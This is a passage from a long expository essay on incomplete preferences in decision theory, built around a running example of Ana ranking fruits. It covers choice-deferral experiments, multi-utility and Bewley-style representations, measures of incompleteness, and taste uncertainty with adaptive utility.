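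|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Headsets | Pay to defer | 35% | Keeping options open |
| Agranov and Ortoleva | Lotteries | Pay for a coin toss | 29% | Hedging |
| Ong and Qiu | Offers of money | Accept with a chosen probability | 86.5%, for two or more offers | Partial punishment |
| Cettolin and Riedl | Urns | Use a random device | About half, more than once | Liking for randomising |
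| Nielsen and Rigotti, main version | Money gambles | Skip the question | 39% | Saving effort |
| Nielsen and Rigotti, hidden payoffs | Money gambles | Skip the question | 76% | Avoiding arithmetic |

### Imprecise tastes and imprecise beliefs

A person might be unable to rank two of Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles because she doesn't know precisely how likely a verb is, or because she doesn't know how much risk she is willing to take. The researchers call these imprecise beliefs and imprecise tastes. When they asked people for the probability of a verb, 47 per cent said they weren't certain of their answer. Of these, 43 per cent had reported a gap, compared with 36 per cent of those who were certain, a difference that could be due to chance. People who gave a wider range of probabilities were no more likely to report gaps.

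Nielsen and Rigotti then ran the experiment with about 300 new people and told them that the probability was exactly one third or one half. Of these people, 37 per cent reported a gap, almost the same share as before. Nielsen and Rigotti concluded that imprecise tastes mattered more than imprecise beliefs.

Cettolin and Riedl's results seem to conflict with Nielsen and Rigotti's conclusion, since people randomised repeatedly when they didn't know an urn's mixture and hardly ever when they did. The design explains part of the difference, because both urns offered the same €15 prize. Participants needed only to judge which urn was more likely to pay, so their attitude to risk didn't matter. The second experiment is harder to reconcile. It asked people to compare an urn with a sure payment, where attitude to risk does matter, yet few seemed unable to rank the two. But Agranov and Ortoleva found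 that people randomised over large ranges in a later experiment with lotteries and sure sums, so the evidence on this kind of choice is divided.

### Gaps and mistakes

The participants in Nielsen and Rigotti's main experiment also answered the same questions in a version where they had to rank one gamble above the other. When they had stated a strict preference in the version with four answers, they chose the opposite gamble 14 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of people did so at least once. The researchers suggest that these reversals reveal gaps that people don't know they have. If so, 98 per cent of participants had a gap of one kind or the other.

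That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who reverses 14 per cent of her answers purely by accident has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of making no reversals in about 45 comparisons. Accidents were fairly common. When one gamble paid more whatever the word turned out to be, participants failed to rank it higher 11 per cent of the time. Better evidence is that people tended to reverse their answers on the questions where others reported gaps, with a correlation of about 0.8. But this could also be because people make more mistakes on difficult questions.

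Forcing people to choose made their answers less transitive. Violations appeared in 4.0 per cent of forced choices, compared with 1.7 per cent of strict preferences when people could skip, or 3.3 per cent counting violations that involve ties. But most violations in forced choices involved gambles that people thought they could rank. Only 29 per cent of these violations involved a pair that the person had called tied or been unable to rank, compared with 22 per cent of the choices that obeyed transitivity.

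Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, count three experiments, including the headset experiment and Nielsen and Rigotti's, in which people chose more consistently when they didn't have to choose every time. This may be because forced choices produce arbitrary answers where people's rankings have gaps. But people with total orderings would show the same pattern if they made more mistakes on hard questions, since those who can skip will leave out many of the hardest.

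### People who choose consistently

Dohmen and Gerasimou's own experiment offers more support for total orderings. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of lotteries, five times each, and let them avoid choosing at a small expected cost. By the last round, 57.5 per cent of people chose as if they had a strict total ordering, and 40 per cent also satisfied expected utility theory. Both shares had nearly doubled since the first round. When the analysis allowed for ties, about a quarter of participants made choices that fitted a total ordering across all 75 decisions. People seldom avoided choosing, and did so mostly when the lotteries were complicated or none was clearly best.

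Participants received no feedback or new information, so they can't have become more consistent by discovering what the prizes were like. They may have closed gaps in their rankings by thinking, which would make those gaps tentative in Sen's sense. They may have made fewer mistakes with practice. Or they may have settled on arbitrary answers and remembered them, as in Ariely and colleagues' coherent arbitrariness. Even in the last round, more than two in five participants made choices that did not fit a strict total ordering.

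People can also be fairly consistent when they don't know the probabilities. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets. Each asset paid out in a different state of the world, and participants knew the exact probability of only one state. Only 13 per cent were perfectly consistent with maximising a utility function, but for at least 68 per cent, the inconsistencies amounted to wasting less than a tenth of the budget. Overall, participants were as consistent as those in a similar experiment who knew all the probabilities.

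This is good evidence that people can choose consistently without knowing the probabilities, but it can't show that they were able to rank every pair of options. Someone who couldn't rank the portfolios would still choose consistently if she always bought equal amounts of all three assets.

### From money to unfamiliar goods

Nearly all of these experiments paid in money. People may not know how much risk to accept for an extra $5, but they know that $14 is better than $9, whereas Ana doesn't know whether durian is better than an apple. The 3 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often she would be unable to rank two unfamiliar fruits. Nielsen and Rigotti regard their main figures as a lower bound, and the comparisons with hidden payoffs suggest that gaps are more common when people don't know what they would be getting. How much more common they are for unfamiliar goods remains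 unclear, because even participants who couldn't see a payoff knew that it was between $0 and $20.

The conclusion about tastes and beliefs may not hold for unfamiliar options either. Telling people the probability of a verb removed a kind of ignorance that had caused few gaps, whereas telling Ana what durian tastes like would remove ignorance about the prize itself. The headset experiments came closest to testing this, because participants in the first experiment could try the products on before their final choice and those in the second could not. But the costs of deferring and switching also differed, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. An experimenter could isolate it by letting half of the participants taste some unfamiliar fruits beforehand and counting the comparisons each group skipped.

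### Learning from people who can't decide

Gaps in people's rankings also matter when someone uses their comparisons to design a decision rule. Researchers have asked people to choose between pairs of patients to learn how software should allocate kidneys, and developers of language models ask people which of two responses is better. Both often require an answer for every pair. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) used simulations to estimate how much this requirement hinders programs that infer a person's priorities.

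In Flanigan and Si's model, a person has several priorities and adds up the support for each option separately. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.6 to the years of life a kidney would add and 0.4 to whether the patient has dependants. Patient A leads by 0.5 on the first and patient B by 0.6 on the second. The support for A is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the support for B is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the difference is less than a certain fraction of the total, the person can't decide. If that fraction is a quarter, the cut-off is 0.25 × 0.54 = 0.135. The difference is only 0.06, so she is in conflict. If the total is very small, Flanigan and Si call her indifferent, even though the support for the two options may not be exactly equal.

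Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney decisions. They found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 people, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was difficult.

The simulations used 40 sets of weights on five priorities. When the simulated people were stuck but had to answer, they tossed a coin, followed their most important decisive priority, or chose the candidate most like themselves. The learner instead modelled every answer as a weighing of all the priorities, with some random noise. Its estimates of the weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. Decisions based on these estimates were still good on average, losing between 0.5 and 2.6 per cent of the typical difference in value between the best and worst candidates. In the worst cases, they lost between 17 and 39 per cent of the largest such difference.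 Choosing the most similar candidate did the most damage by both measures.

Letting people say "I can't decide" avoided these distortions and gave the learner useful information. Suppose the first person's weights are unknown, except that they add up to 1. If she chooses patient A and there is no noise, the learner can infer that her weight on years of life is above 0.55. If she says she is in conflict, the learner can infer a narrower range, between 0.42 and 0.67.

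In one set of simulations with moderate indecision, the learner's error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2 when it used undecided answers. With forced answers the error was 0.16, even though the simulated people answered exactly as the learner assumed. When the learner discarded undecided answers, the error was 0.34. Nielsen and Rigotti also left such answers out of their estimates, but did so to encourage honest reports. Letting people distinguish conflict from indifference, rather than use one answer for both, made almost no difference. Forced answers worked better only when people were undecided about nearly everything.

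These gains depend on honest reporting, and real people might say they can't decide just to save effort. The learner also picked its own questions and might gain less from random ones. Flanigan and Si think the problem extends to preference data for language models, but they tested it on candidates described by five known features. The features of a good response are much harder to list.

Some priorities don't show up in single comparisons. Suppose someone wants each of two people to receive one of two goods, but very slightly favours the first person. If asked about each good separately, she may choose the first person both times. A standard learner would then infer that the first person should get both goods. Letting her report indecision wouldn't correct this mistake, because she had no trouble answering either question.

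## What replaces the utility function when the ordering is partial?

No single utility function can represent Ana's ranking of the five fruits, because a utility function ranks every pair and Ana's ranking leaves some pairs unranked. One remedy is to keep a single function but require it only to match the comparisons Ana makes. Another is to use several functions and attribute a comparison to Ana only when all of them agree on it. The second approach has become standard. Hill (2016) describes the usual method as dropping the completeness axiom, keeping the other axioms, and replacing the single function or probability measure with a set of them.

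### What one function can still do

For lotteries over finitely many prizes, Aumann proved that an agent with incomplete preferences can still have a utility function of a weaker kind. For any lotteries p and q, it satisfies two conditions:

- if p ≻ q, then p has the higher expected utility;
- if p ~ q, then p and q have the same expected utility.

In the standard theory these implications also run backwards, so a higher expected utility always means a preference. Here it may mean nothing.

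The theorem keeps the independence axiom, under which mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportions doesn't change how they compare. It also needs a mild continuity condition. Suppose a ticket gives Ana some chance of a durian and otherwise a salak. If she prefers the ticket to an apple however small that chance is, the condition implies that she doesn't prefer the apple to the salak.

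Such a function helps Ana find a reasonable choice. An option with the highest value on the menu is maximal, which means she prefers nothing else there to it. If she did prefer another option, that option would have a higher value.

But the function can't show where her gaps are. Suppose a modeller gives each crisp apple 0.4, and the durian and the salak 0.55 each. Gorno and Monteiro (2021) point out in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* that equal values, like those of the durian and the salak, could mean a tie or a gap. The durian's higher value could mean that Ana prefers it to the apple or that she can't rank the two. Someone who read every equal value as a tie and every higher value as a preference would wrongly conclude that she had a total ordering.

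Gorno and Monteiro also studied when a function of this kind exists for options in general, not just lotteries. Such a function exists only if the agent's comparisons never form a cycle that contains a strict preference. This condition is enough if the options can be listed one by one, even in an endless list. It isn't enough for the juice blends that someone ranks by apple juice first and pear juice second. That ordering is total, but it has no function even of the weaker kind.

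In 1964 Aumann reported that one of the theorems in his paper was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the ordering, or under either of two stronger continuity conditions. Another theorem needed a corresponding change, and Aumann published a further correction in 2019.

### Two functions for Ana

In a multi-utility representation, x ≽ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in a set. Ana's set could contain just two functions, u₁ for someone who loves rich, custardy food and u₂ for someone who loves crisp, sharp food.

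| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Green apple | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bruised apple | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Durian | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Salak | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The durian is better than a crisp apple according to u₁ (0.9 against 0.4) and worse according to u₂ (0.2 against 0.4), so Ana has a gap between them. She also has a gap between the salak and a crisp apple, because the salak is worse according to u₁ (0.3 against 0.4) and better according to u₂ (0.8 against 0.4). The two functions give opposite rankings for the durian and the salak, and for each of them against the bruised apple, so those pairs are gaps too. Both functions rank the crisp apples equally and above the bruised one. The table therefore reproduces all of Ana's original answers, with one tie, two strict preferences and seven gaps. A rotten apple worth 0.1 in both functions would rank below everything else.

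The modeller's earlier numbers were the averages of these two columns. Any weighted average that gives both functions some weight respects Ana's preferences in the way Aumann required. With three quarters of the weight on u₁, the durian gets 0.725 and the salak 0.425, so the apparent tie disappears although Ana's preferences have not changed.

Adding a coin worth 0.05 to the durian raises its value in both functions, to 0.95 and 0.25, so Ana prefers the durian with the coin to the durian alone. She still can't rank the durian with the coin against the salak, because 0.95 is more than 0.3 but 0.25 is less than 0.8. The coin would have to be worth at least 0.6 to make the durian at least as good as the salak in both functions.

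The coin adds the same amount whichever function we use, but this fact is lost if we give each option only a range of values. The plain durian ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 and the durian with the coin from 0.25 to 0.95. If we ranked one option above another only when its lowest value exceeded the other's highest, the overlap would leave these two unranked, even though Ana obviously prefers the durian with the coin.

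Ranges also lose information about lotteries. Consider a ticket that gives Ana a durian or a salak with equal probability:

- according to u₁, it is worth ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6;
- according to u₂, it is worth ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5.

Both values exceed 0.4, so Ana prefers the ticket to a crisp apple, although she prefers neither fruit to the apple. She would prefer the ticket at any chance of durian between one sixth and two thirds. This is because the function that gives one fruit a low value gives the other a high value. Averaging the ends of the two fruits' ranges would miss this and give the ticket a range of 0.25 to 0.85, which includes the apple's 0.4.

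Evren (2012) notes in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that an interval model by Manzini and Mariotti rules out this pattern. In the model, an even lottery over two options can't beat a third if all three are unranked against one another. The rule has some appeal. The ticket is bound to give Ana a fruit she doesn't prefer to the apple, so preferring the ticket conflicts with a plausible principle about risk.

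### When does a suitable set exist?

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001, published 2004) that a set of utility functions can represent a partial ordering of lotteries exactly. In their representation, p ≽ q holds if and only if lottery p has at least as high an expected utility as lottery q under every function in the set.

The ordering has to meet these conditions:

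- *Reflexivity and transitivity.* Every lottery is at least as good as itself, and the comparisons chain together in the usual way.
- *Independence.* For any lottery r and any α between 0 and 1, p ≽ q holds exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.
- *Continuity.* If one series of lotteries approaches p, another approaches q, and each lottery in the first series is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then p ≽ q.

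The main idea of the proof is geometric. We can describe a lottery by its probabilities of an apple, a durian and a salak. The apple for certain is (1, 0, 0) and the even ticket is (0, ½, ½), so moving from the apple to the ticket changes the probabilities by (−1, ½, ½). Independence implies that whether such a change is an improvement depends only on its direction. So if moving from the apple to the ticket is an improvement for Ana, she also gains when we take ten percentage points from the apple in any lottery and split them equally between the other two fruits.

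A change is favourable if it leads to a lottery that Ana ranks at least as high as the one she started with. Any positive multiple of a favourable change is favourable, and so is the sum of two favourable changes, so the favourable changes form a convex cone. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Such a cone is the overlap of half-spaces, each containing the changes for which some weighted sum of the changes in probability is zero or more. If we use the weights as utilities, that sum is the change in expected utility. Each half-space therefore supplies one utility function, and a change is favourable exactly when it does not lower expected utility under any of these functions.

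When the ordering is total, every change is favourable or its reverse is, so the cone of favourable changes fills at least a half-space and one utility function is enough to represent it. When some options can't be compared, the cone is narrower, and defining it takes more than one half-space, each with its own utility function.

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same ordering. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) restates the condition that two sets do so if they become identical once we include every function we can build from their members. We can build these by multiplying a function by a positive number, adding a constant, averaging functions and taking limits. Adding the average of u₁ and u₂ to Ana's set therefore changes none of her comparisons, so the number of functions doesn't measure how incomplete her ordering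 is.

Another problem with ranges is that their width depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units. If we multiply u₂ by ten, Ana's ordering stays the same, but the apple's utility now ranges from 0.4 to 4 and the durian's from 0.9 to 2. For the same reason, the table doesn't imply that Ana would enjoy durian more if u₁ were right than she would enjoy salak if u₂ were right.

### Unfamiliar tastes and unfamiliar risks

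Suppose Ana knows that a ripe durian is worth 0.9 to her, an unripe one 0.1, and an apple 0.4. At an unfamiliar stall, she can say only that the chance of getting a ripe durian is between 20 and 60 per cent. The expected value of buying one is then between 0.26 and 0.58. The apple's value falls within that range, so she can't rank the two options, even though she knows her own tastes.

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, models this kind of gap with one utility function u and a set Π of probability distributions. The agent prefers x to y exactly when the expected utility of x is higher for every distribution in Π:

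x ≻ y if and only if E_π[u(x)] > E_π[u(y)] for every π in Π.

The name comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. Bewley's agent has complete preferences over lotteries with known probabilities, so every gap in her preferences comes from her beliefs. Her whole ordering is complete exactly when Π contains a single distribution.

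One of Bewley's motives was to explain why people who disagree don't bet with each other more often. In the standard theory, if Ana puts the chance that a durian is ripe at 40 per cent and a friend puts it at 65, both should welcome a small bet at even odds. Suppose instead that Ana's range is 20 to 60 per cent and the friend's is 50 to 80. No odds would make a bet attractive to both across their whole ranges, because the friend's lowest probability is below Ana's highest.

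Bewley's model suits an unfamiliar risk, while a set of utility functions suits an unfamiliar taste. The patient who can't trade years against quality of life needs several utility functions, because better information about the chances of survival wouldn't determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls the two sources of incompleteness indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. It shows that, given independence and continuity, a partial form of completeness characterises the two models jointly.

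An agent can also be undecided about both probabilities and utilities. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, allow a set of probabilities and a set of utility functions. In their model, the agent prefers one option to another when the first has higher expected utility under every combination of a probability and a utility function from these sets.

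Suppose Ana has never tasted durian, and the chance of a ripe one is between 50 and 90 per cent. As in the earlier table, ripe durian is worth 0.9 to her under one utility function and 0.2 under the other. Unripe durian is worth 0.1 under both. The possible expected values are as follows.

| Function | 50% chance of ripe | 90% chance of ripe |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| u₂ | 0.15 | 0.19 |

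The apple is still worth 0.4. Learning the exact chance of a ripe durian wouldn't settle the comparison, because u₁ ranks the durian higher throughout the range and u₂ ranks the apple higher. Learning which function is right would settle it without any further information about the stall.

These models differ slightly in what counts as a strict preference. Suppose a spoonful of sugar raises the value of durian from 0.2 to 0.3 under u₂ and leaves it unchanged under u₁. In Dubra and colleagues' representation, Ana strictly prefers the sweetened durian, because its value is at least as high under both functions and higher under one. The rules of Bewley and of Galaabaatar and Karni require a higher value under every function, so under those rules she doesn't strictly prefer it.

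This difference comes from two versions of continuity. Dubra and colleagues require weak comparisons to hold in the limit. Bewley requires that if Ana prefers one option to another, she also prefers anything close enough to the first. The preference for sweetened durian fails Bewley's condition, since a one-in-a-million chance of getting a salak instead would make it worse than plain durian according to u₁. Karni and Vierø cite a 1971 theorem by David Schmeidler to explain why theorists have to choose between the two versions. With the usual definitions, an ordering of lotteries that contains any strict preference and satisfies both is complete.

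One could also let Ana rank x at least as high as y when *at least one* function does, rather than requiring unanimity. This makes every pair comparable, but it breaks transitivity. The plain durian would be at least as good as the salak because of u₁, and the salak at least as good as the durian with the coin because of u₂. Transitivity would then make the plain durian at least as good as the same durian with a coin, but both functions rank it strictly lower. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, describe the same contrast for sets of probabilities. Requiring a ranking to hold under all of them preserves transitivity but gives up completeness, while requiring it to hold under only one preserves completeness but gives up transitivity.

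### What learning does to the set

If Ana tastes the durian and loves it, we can discard u₂. Only u₁ is left, so she ranks the durian first, then the crisp apples, the bruised apple and the salak. This one tasting closes all seven gaps in her ordering, including those that involve the salak, which she still hasn't tried.

That happened only because the set assumed that anyone who loves durian dislikes salak. A more realistic set also includes u₃, in which she likes both fruits (0.9 for durian and 0.8 for salak), and u₄, in which she likes neither (0.2 and 0.3). If she loves the durian, u₁ and u₃ remain. The durian now ranks above everything else, which closes four gaps, but she still can't rank the salak against any of the apples. After tasting the salak too, she has one function left and a total ordering.

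Adding u₄ also means she no longer prefers the even ticket to a crisp apple, because the ticket is worth only 0.25 under u₄. Her earlier preference depended on ruling out in advance that she might dislike both fruits.

Discarding functions never removes a comparison. If all four functions rank x at least as high as y, so do any two of them. The ordering becomes total when the remaining functions differ only in their units and starting point. A gap is tentative in Sen's sense if further experience or thought can rule out enough functions to close it. If Ana tastes both fruits and still can't weigh richness against sharpness, both u₁ and u₂ remain in the set.

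An agent may be able to rank every fruit before she can rank every lottery. Suppose that after both tastings Ana values salak at 0.3 and apple at 0.4, but durian could be worth either 0.7 or 0.9. She can now rank durian above apple and apple above salak. Suppose also that a ticket gives her durian with probability π and salak otherwise. If durian is worth 0.9, the ticket is better than the apple when π is above one sixth. If durian is worth 0.7, π has to be above one quarter. When π is between one sixth and one quarter, she can't rank the ticket against the apple, much as Aumann's drinker couldn't name the exact mixture of coffee and tea that was as good as cocoa.

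Learning about risks works differently, because new evidence may change every probability in the set without eliminating any of them. Karni and Vierø give an example with an urn of blue, green and yellow balls. The agent puts the chance of blue between 1/3 and 2/3, of green between 0 and 1/3, and of yellow between 1/3 and 2/3. She then learns that there are no yellow balls, and updates each distribution by Bayes' rule:

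new chance of blue = blue ÷ (blue + green).

The new chance of blue is 1/2 if blue and green were both 1/3, and 1 if green was 0. Her range for blue is now 1/2 wide, up from 1/3, although she knows more about the urn. So new information about a risk can make some options harder to compare.

### How incomplete is an ordering?

Karni and Vierø measure incomplete tastes by a range of unranked sure sums, and they also measure incomplete beliefs. In the durian example, Ana compares two tickets with the same prizes, one that wins if the durian is ripe and one that wins with a known probability. The measure is the width of the range of known probabilities at which she can't rank the tickets. In the Galaabaatar–Karni model, this width equals the difference between her highest and lowest probability that the durian is ripe, whatever the prizes and her attitude to risk. If her probabilities range from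 20 to 60 per cent, the measure is 0.4.

Their overall measure combines tastes and beliefs by comparing the bet on the durian with sure sums of money. Suppose the bet pays £100, and Ana has two utility functions for money. One is risk-neutral, with utility proportional to the amount, and the other is cautious, with utility equal to the square root of the amount. At a 20 per cent chance of winning, the bet is worth £20 by the neutral function and £4 by the cautious one. At 60 per cent, it is worth £60 and £36.

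| What is imprecise | Sure sums she can't rank against the bet | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chance, with the neutral function | £20 to £60 | £40 |
| Only her attitude to risk, at a 20% chance | £4 to £20 | £16 |
| Only her attitude to risk, at a 60% chance | £36 to £60 | £24 |
| Both | £4 to £60 | £56 |

We can't add a measure of beliefs to a measure of tastes, because the effect of a person's attitude to risk depends on the chance of winning. Karni and Vierø showed that, as the stake shrinks towards zero, the overall measure divided by the stake approaches the measure of beliefs, so attitudes to risk hardly matter when there is little to lose.

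A strict test can compare how incomplete two people's orderings are. One person's ordering is more incomplete than another's at a given bet if the sums she can't rank against the bet include all those the other person can't rank. This relation is a partial ordering, so it can't compare every pair of people. If Ana can't rank sums from £20 to £60 against the bet and a friend can't rank sums from £70 to £90, neither range contains the other. Comparing the widths of the ranges, £40 and £20, makes Ana's ordering the more incomplete. Where the strict test applies, it is more informative about behaviour. In Karni and Vierø's model of investment, an investor whose tastes and beliefs are more incomplete by that test could end up with any of a larger set of portfolios, so her choices are harder to predict.

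Two people can have equal measures of belief incompleteness for every event and still hold different beliefs. In an example Karni and Vierø borrow, there are three possible states of the world, and two agents both put the probability of the first between 1/2 and 2/3, the second between 1/6 and 1/2, and the third between 0 and 1/6. For one agent, the first probability always exceeds the third by exactly 1/2. For the other, the difference can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3. If both are neutral about risk, the first agent values a bet that pays £1 in the first state and costs £1 in the third at exactly 50p, while the second can't rank it against any sum between about 33p and 67p. The ranges of probabilities don't show how the probabilities move together, just as ranges of utility didn't for the coin.

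An experimenter could use these measures only if people reported their ranges accurately. Karni and Vierø extend a payment scheme that rewards them for doing so. For the bet on a ripe durian, Ana reports a lower and an upper probability, and the experimenter draws a random number r between 0 and 1. What she gets depends on r:

- if r is at or below her lower figure, she gets the bet on the durian;
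- if r is at or above her upper figure, she gets a ticket that wins the same prize with probability r;
- if r is in between, she chooses between the two later, but every payoff is slightly smaller.

A participant who reports too wide a range may incur the penalty for postponing a choice she could already have made. If she reports too narrow a range, she may be stuck with an option she would later have turned down. When the penalty is small enough, she does best to report her true range. The proof assumes that some impulse or piece of news will settle the choice for her in the meantime. People who always fill gaps in their preferences by a fixed rule, such as assuming the worst probability, have no reason to wait, so they would report a single figure and the experimenter would miss the gaps.

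### Infinitely many prizes

Ana has only five fruits to rank, but if a prize can be any weight of fruit or any sum of money, there are infinitely many possible prizes. The theorem of Dubra and colleagues covers cases such as all sums from £0 to £100. Under its continuity axiom, £5.00 and £5.01 count as nearly the same prize. Dubra and colleagues left open whether the result still holds when each lottery has finitely many prizes and the axiom does not depend on how similar the prizes are.

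Leonetti showed that if the theorem's continuity axiom is weakened, the theorem still holds when the possible prizes can be listed one by one, but fails for any larger set, such as all the points on a line. For these larger sets, some partial orderings satisfy the axioms, yet no set of expected-utility functions reproduces them.

*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* finds a similar limit in a more abstract setting and gives a condition that restores the result. Roughly, there must be a list of favourable comparisons such that the value difference in any other favourable comparison is at most a finite multiple of the difference in one on the list. The orderings that fail are complicated, so this is unlikely to affect a model of someone choosing fruit.

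Earlier versions of the model that combines several tastes with several beliefs assumed finitely many prizes. *Multiple tastes and beliefs with an infinite prize space* (Hara and Riella, 2023) removes that restriction. Borie derives the combined model in Savage's framework, with more flexibility about the possible outcomes.

### Where do the functions come from?

Given a ranking, the theorems guarantee that some set of functions fits it, but they don't show how to find that set for someone who hasn't tried the options. If Ana knows only the names of the two fruits, the set should perhaps include functions that give them almost any value. She would still prefer a durian with a coin to one without, but she could no longer rank either fruit above a rotten apple. Each restriction on the set must therefore be based on something she knows, such as how durian smells or that other people enjoy it.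 Even a large set may contain no function that matches her actual reaction, in which case her first taste would rule out all of them.

The functions can be interpreted in several ways. Leonetti mentions an agent who is unsure of her future tastes, a group whose members each have their own utility function, and a car buyer who cares about price, safety and style. Evren compares the agent in Dubra and colleagues' model to a coalition that follows the Pareto rule, ranking one option above another only if no member objects and at least one is in favour. The interpretation affects what an agent can learn from experience. Ana can find out which prediction of her tastes was right by trying durian, but the car buyer can't learn from a test drive that price doesn't matter.

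The set also doesn't determine what Ana should take when its members rank the options differently. On a menu of one crisp apple, the durian and the salak, all three fruits are maximal. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues call a choice "objectively rational" when every probability in a set supports it, and pair the resulting ranking with a second relation based on the same set. Bewley adds a preference for the status quo, which he acknowledges is an extra assumption that rationality permits but doesn't require.

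## Could the agent have a total ordering and be unsure of its own tastes?

We can also read Ana's two utility functions as two guesses about her tastes. She could assign a probability to each guess and rank the fruits by their probability-weighted average value, instead of requiring the two functions to agree. She would then have a total ordering, and what looked like a preferential gap would be uncertainty about her own tastes.

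Suppose she thinks each function is equally likely to be hers:

- the durian is worth ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55;
- the salak is worth ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.55.

The two fruits tie, and both rank above a crisp apple, which is worth 0.40 under either function. Adding a coin worth 0.05 to the durian raises its value to 0.60 and breaks the tie, as the sweetening test requires. All seven gaps are gone, although Ana has learned nothing new about the fruit.

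Taste uncertainty is the main alternative to the view that people have gaps in their preferences, because it explains much of the same behaviour. If Ana is unsure of her tastes, she can rank every pair of options at every moment and still say "I don't mind", ask for a sample and change her mind after one bite.

A lottery ticket can help distinguish the two accounts. If Ana ranks by averages, the value of a ticket for a durian or a salak lies between the values of the two fruits, so she can prefer the ticket to an apple only if she also prefers at least one of the fruits to the apple. If she ranks by agreement between the functions, she can prefer the ticket to the apple while preferring neither fruit to it. Finding this pattern in an experiment would be evidence of a gap, unless the participants simply liked leaving things to chance.

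### Precise odds and a common scale

Averaging works only if Ana assigns an exact probability to each function. If she gives the first function probability π, the durian is worth 0.2 + 0.7π and the salak is worth 0.8 − 0.5π.

| Probability of u₁ | Durian | Durian with coin | Salak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

If she can say only that the probability is between 40 and 60 per cent, neither fruit is better across the whole range, and the coin doesn't change that, so she has a gap again. Her other six gaps stay closed because both fruits are worth more than 0.40 throughout the range. She could settle on 50 per cent because she has no reason to favour either function, but that is another form of the symmetry argument for a tie.

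Averaging also requires a common scale. Multiplying every value in the second function by ten doesn't change a ranking by agreement, but it changes the averages to 1.45 for the durian, 2.2 for the crisp apple and 4.15 for the salak, so the durian drops from joint first place to below the apple. To rule out such rescaling, Ana has to judge how much a difference in enjoyment under one palate matters compared with a difference under the other.

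If the difference between a bruised apple and a crisp one matters equally to the agent whichever palate she has, it can serve as a unit for both utility functions. This assumption is reasonable when she is unsure only whether she likes durian. Such a unit is harder to find when an experience might change how much she cares about everything else.

### Learning one's own utility function

The theory of adaptive utility, which Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot introduced in the 1970s, turns this idea into a model of learning. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes it as a theory in which the agent's values depend on an unknown quantity that she learns about by Bayesian updating. When an outcome brings more or less utility than she expected, she revises her expectations.

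Suppose Ana starts at even odds. A durian would please her with probability 80 per cent if the first function is hers and 30 per cent if the second is. If it pleases her, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first function to

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

The durian is now worth about 0.71 to her and the salak 0.44. If the durian disappoints her, the probability falls to about 0.22, and the values become 0.36 for the durian and 0.69 for the salak. Either result changes her estimates of both fruits but leaves her uncertain about each.

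Before the tasting, she thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that the durian will please her. Her average estimate afterwards will therefore be 0.55 × 0.71 + 0.45 × 0.36, or about 0.55, the same as before. A Bayesian can expect her valuation to change, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average, because if she did, she should have changed it already.

Experimenters can test for careful Bayesian learning by showing people a high or low random number before they bid on an unfamiliar food. If the number shifts their first bids, but both groups value the food equally on average after tasting it, at least one group started with a predictably wrong estimate. That would count against such learning, but it wouldn't show that anyone had a gap in their preferences, because someone without a gap can also start with a poor estimate.

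In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) treat early exploration as an investment in learning about one's own utility function, much as Ana's first durian was worth more to her when she had many meals left. Houlding (2008) writes in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* that adaptive utility theory had been developed little since they introduced it, and that its foundations were largely unexplored.

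### Paying to keep options open

Someone who expects to learn her tastes later has a reason to keep her options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and pick one item from it later. In the usual theory, a menu is worth as much as its best item. Kreps allowed a menu to be worth more than any single item on it, but required it to be at least as good as every smaller menu it contains.

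A formula of this kind gives the value of a menu A as

V(A) = Σ π(u) · max u(x),

where the sum runs over the utility functions the person might turn out to have, π(u) is the probability of each, and the maximum is over the items x in A. The maximum comes inside the sum because she will know her tastes when she picks.

Suppose Ana must choose today which fruits will be on tomorrow's menu, and will learn tonight which utility function is hers. If the two functions are equally likely, a menu with only the durian or only the salak is worth 0.55, and a menu with both is worth ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.85. She would pay up to six coins to have both fruits on the menu, even though she ranks them as tied. If the tie were between two familiar apples, she would have no reason to pay to have both.

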